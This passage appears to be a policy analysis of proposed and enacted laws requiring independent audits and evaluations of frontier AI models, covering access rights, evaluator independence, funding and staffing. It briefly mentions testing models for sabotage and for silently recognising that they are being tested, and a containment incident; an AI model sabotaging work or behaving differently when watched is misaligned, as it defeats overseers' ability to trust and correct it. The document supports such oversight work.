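A law could require developers to give outsiders access to their models and records, so that developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by withdrawing access. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois has already passed an audit law, and Massachusetts and Congress are considering stronger ones. These proposals would guarantee access for some evaluator, but the developer would still choose which one. Today's evaluators would also have to grow quickly to do all the work.

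### What the rules require

Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, independent outsiders should evaluate models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but leaves that term largely undefined. It also excuses a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty. In June 2026 the EU was still deciding who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts for a workshop on how independent and skilled external evaluators must be.

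New York passed an audit requirement but dropped it from the final Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Companies have objected to such requirements, arguing that there are no certified auditors or agreed methods.

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law begins to take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

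The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has kept its own published safety promises. The audit can expose a developer that skipped a promised test, but not one that promised too little. For example, if a developer promises to run a sabotage test 100 times, and does so without seeing any sabotage, the auditor can confirm that it kept its promise. But 100 clean runs are still compatible with a true sabotage rate of about 3%.

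In July the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would require both a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of leading developers' models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would look for risks of catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, whereas Massachusetts wanted to take the engine apart and rebuild it every few months.

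The proposal may never become law. The state's House passed its version of the bill without any rules on frontier AI, and on 3 December the two chambers were still negotiating. If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, the proposal lapses (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to have a yearly audit similar to Illinois's. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. The bill also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

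Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

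| Rule | Latest status | What outsiders check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Systemic risks | For each model, with exceptions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, without the audit clause | No required audit | |
| Illinois law | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Whether the developer keeps its own promises | Yearly |
| Massachusetts proposal | In negotiation on 3 December 2026 | Compliance with the law | Yearly |
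| | | Catastrophic risks | At least every 120 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Sent to committee in July 2026 | Whether the developer keeps its own promises | Yearly |
| | | Whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate | At least every six months |

### What a right of access would change

METR can currently study a developer's internal models only if the developer agrees. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment Senator Rush offered the day before the Massachusetts Senate vote, would entitle evaluators to everything "reasonably necessary" for their work. This would include the developer's most capable models, unredacted versions of its published documents and reasonable answers to questions. The developer could still forbid copying or make evaluators read documents at its offices.

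The FRONTIER Act would give verification organisations access to records, staff and systems. A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day. A verification organisation would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report.

Evaluators and developers could still disagree about what access is reasonably necessary. Apollo might ask for a model's activations to check whether it recognises that it is being tested without saying so, and the developer might reply that the chain of thought is enough. If the dispute went to court, the developer could replace the model with a newer one before a judge ruled. Regulations that listed the minimum access for each kind of test would prevent many such disputes, though somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

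A legal right would also weaken developers' control over publication. In Massachusetts, evaluators would publish their own risk reports within 30 days of delivering them to the developer, with redactions only for reasons set out in the law. They would have to say whether the developer's redactions to its own risk report were appropriate. OpenAI's communications staff could no longer delay a report like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol.

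Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish the report, but the government would receive the full version at the same time as the developer. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. That would have helped with METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic, because an official could have checked the evidence without giving it to competitors. The best arrangement would combine the two proposals: the evaluator would publish its report, and the government could read the redacted parts.

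Under both American proposals, the developer would still choose its evaluator. METR would have a right to see OpenAI's models only after OpenAI had hired it, and OpenAI could hire someone else next time. The pollution audits in Gujarat became more honest when auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, but neither proposal requires random assignment. A minimum contract of several years would at least make it harder for a developer to replace an evaluator after one unfavourable report.

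Under the Massachusetts amendment, developers may pay evaluators only if no other source of funding exists, and the payment must be at market rates and not depend on the evaluation's result. Evaluators must also have no "financial dependence" on the developer. These rules may conflict for a small organisation. If an evaluator with a yearly budget of $7.2 million earned $2 million from one developer, 28% of its budget would come from that developer. The amendment sets no percentage at which dependence begins.

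The amendment would let the state contribute money or arrange a pooled fund. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, start such a fund with developers' money. The Forum's fund would be quick to set up but less independent than one run by outsiders.

### Voluntary standards and a safe harbour

Both American proposals require compliance audits to follow "generally accepted" practices, but AI auditing has few. Voluntary groups that write standards now may therefore be deciding what the law will later require of these audits.

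AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets common rules for evaluators' independence. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum's public launch in San Diego and its promise of a new standard for independent evaluations. But the standard is voluntary, so evaluators can ignore it and developers can hire those that do.

The Massachusetts amendment would probably cover some of the conflicts of interest that Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 misses. An evaluator would have to tell the state attorney general about its funding, its recent work for the developer and anything else that could reasonably bear on its independence. A pending job offer would probably count. Lying to an attorney general is also riskier than breaking a voluntary rule.

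AVERI, the nonprofit that designs audit standards, is trying to make audits comparable. Brundage, of AVERI, and many co-authors (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The paper sets out eight principles, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, audit results are hard to compare because developers define risks differently. The Illinois law does little to fix this, because two developers with very different promises could both pass. A shared standard would let readers see which promise was weaker.

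Developers also want to influence the standards. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends ways to design evaluations now that models can use tools and work over many steps. OpenAI knows a great deal about this, but its own models would have to pass the resulting tests, so independent evaluators should have the final say.

A safe harbour would help researchers who test public models without an invitation. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, even when the aim is to report a flaw. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies.

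A legal safe harbour would let many more people test models without evaluators having to hire them. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside researchers with legal protection could check some of the companies' results. However, a criminal might pose as a researcher, and a safe harbour would not give anyone access to an unreleased model.

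The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed organisations from being sued by victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model they had assessed, unless the organisation's deliberate misconduct led to death or serious injury. This would spare a small nonprofit ruinous claims, but it would not stop a developer from suing over an embarrassing report when no catastrophe had happened. It would also remove one reason for evaluators to be careful.

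### How much work Massachusetts would create

Suppose the Massachusetts rules cover five developers. One evaluation every 120 days means about three a year for each developer, or 15 in total.

The number could be higher. Under the amendment, each developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days and engage an evaluator within 30 days of each report. If the evaluation had to take place within those 30 days, one might fall on day 30 and the next no earlier than day 180. That gap of at least 150 days would be too long, so the developer would need another evaluation in between. Each developer would then need four evaluations a year, or 20 across all five developers. The yearly compliance audits would add five more pieces of work.

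METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. The Massachusetts evaluations would have to cover that subject, every category of catastrophic risk and the quality of the developer's own risk report. The table therefore uses a low estimate of 27 person-weeks per evaluation, a high estimate of 81 and an assumed working year of 45 weeks per person. The figures in the last column apply if staff spend half their time building tests, reviewing colleagues' work and training recruits.

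| Evaluations a year | Person-weeks for each | Total person-weeks | Staff needed full-time | Staff needed at half their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27 | 405 | 9 | 18 |
| 20 | 27 | 540 | 12 | 24 |
| 15 | 81 | 1,215 | 27 | 54 |
| 20 | 81 | 1,620 | 36 | 72 |

The high estimates are more realistic at first, because evaluators would be covering more risks than METR did and learning each developer's systems. METR and Apollo had about 52 technical staff between them in 2026, so even 54 would be more than both organisations could supply if they did nothing else. The estimates also leave out managers, lawyers and security staff. Evaluations might take less work as evaluators reused their methods, though they would still have to build harder tests for better models.

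Developers could divide each evaluation among specialists, such as SecureBio for biological risks and METR for loss of control. This would suit small evaluators, but it would multiply the paperwork. With three specialists on each evaluation, the specialists would publish 45 to 60 reports a year, or about one a week.

The FRONTIER Act would require fewer reports, only ten a year (two for each of five developers). But it would also require continuous assessment, and extra reports within a week if an evaluator finds that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. If that work required a team of six at each developer, like METR's at Anthropic, it would take 30 people.

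Evaluators might find enough people in a year or two. If four organisations each added one person a month, roughly Apollo's average, they would gain 48 in a year. But they would all recruit from the same small pool, and their experienced staff would have to train newcomers while trying to meet legal deadlines. Under a mandate, evaluators would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but they would face pressure to grow quickly, as Apollo's early donors feared.

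If evaluators could not grow fast enough, less skilled firms would take the work. Under the Massachusetts amendment, compliance auditors must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so a consultancy that once hired such a specialist might qualify. Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), told Massachusetts that its audit requirement raised "significant practical and implementation concerns". They have an interest in avoiding audits, but the objection is reasonable if the rules take effect before there are enough competent auditors.

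General auditing firms could still do much of the compliance work, which would leave specialists free to study the models. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures resembles what these firms already do. But a developer might also hire such a firm for the risk evaluation, and readers might mistake its report for one by METR or Apollo.

Developers disagree about whether the extra scrutiny is worthwhile. Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach and warns that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could prevent harm. Google also disagrees with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's warning seems overstated, because the amendment ties evaluations to a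 calendar and to risk reports, so a developer would not have to finish one before each release. But the reviews would take up time for developers' engineers.

### Introducing a mandate without lowering its quality

Illinois gave the profession about 18 months to prepare. The Massachusetts evaluations could begin in January 2027 or 180 days after a developer first meets the law's definition, whichever is later, but the attorney general would have a year from the date the act took effect to draw up standards for evaluators. The first evaluators could therefore finish several reports before those standards existed.

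Delay also has a drawback, because at recent rates of progress the length of tasks the best models can manage will grow six to 23 times over 18 months. A better compromise would be to start with two risk evaluations a year for each developer. On the high estimate, ten evaluations for five developers would need 36 people spending half their time on them, instead of 54 to 72. Lawmakers could then raise the frequency as evaluators gained experience.

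Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to begin assessments within a year after the Commerce Department first licensed an organisation with room to take on work. That one licence would start the one-year period for all of them, even if the organisation could serve only one. It would be safer to start the period once licensed organisations could serve them all. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on how many organisations have licences and whether they can meet demand, which would provide the evidence for deciding when to start.

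The federal bill could also leave a gap in oversight. It would bar states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets. Commerce would have 180 days to write its licensing rules and would then need time to grant a licence. Assessments might not start for another year after that. If the bar on state rules took effect immediately, Massachusetts's risk evaluations could end well over a year before federal ones replaced them. Congress could avoid this by leaving state rules in place until the federal assessments began.

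Government evaluators could do some of the work in the meantime. The UK's AISI has more technical staff than METR and Apollo combined, and its income does not depend on any developer. In November, New York announced a state-backed centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Training researchers is probably more useful than testing systems, because a government that hires experienced evaluators may take them from METR.

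Governments can also reduce duplication. If several accepted the same evaluation, a small organisation would not have to repeat it for each country. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the United States, develops shared methods for measuring advanced AI. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial.

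Accreditation could keep unqualified firms out, but it could also exclude good ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would have to show that its methods were adequate to ensure that each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. METR and Apollo do not measure a model's benefits, and Apollo declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. An honest evaluator might therefore be unable to promise what accreditation requires, while a less careful firm might promise it readily.

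Licences for particular subjects would fit the existing evaluators better. Apollo could seek one for scheming and SecureBio one for biological risks. Each would only have to show that its methods gave useful evidence and that it reported their limits. The FRONTIER Act already lets a licensed organisation subcontract specialist work, but a small subcontractor would depend on the larger firm that held the licence. The Massachusetts amendment would let developers hire several specialists directly and would offer funding to new evaluators. It would also let the attorney general publish ratings of evaluators based partly on developers' feedback. A harsh report could then lower an evaluator's rating unless the attorney general gave that feedback little weight.
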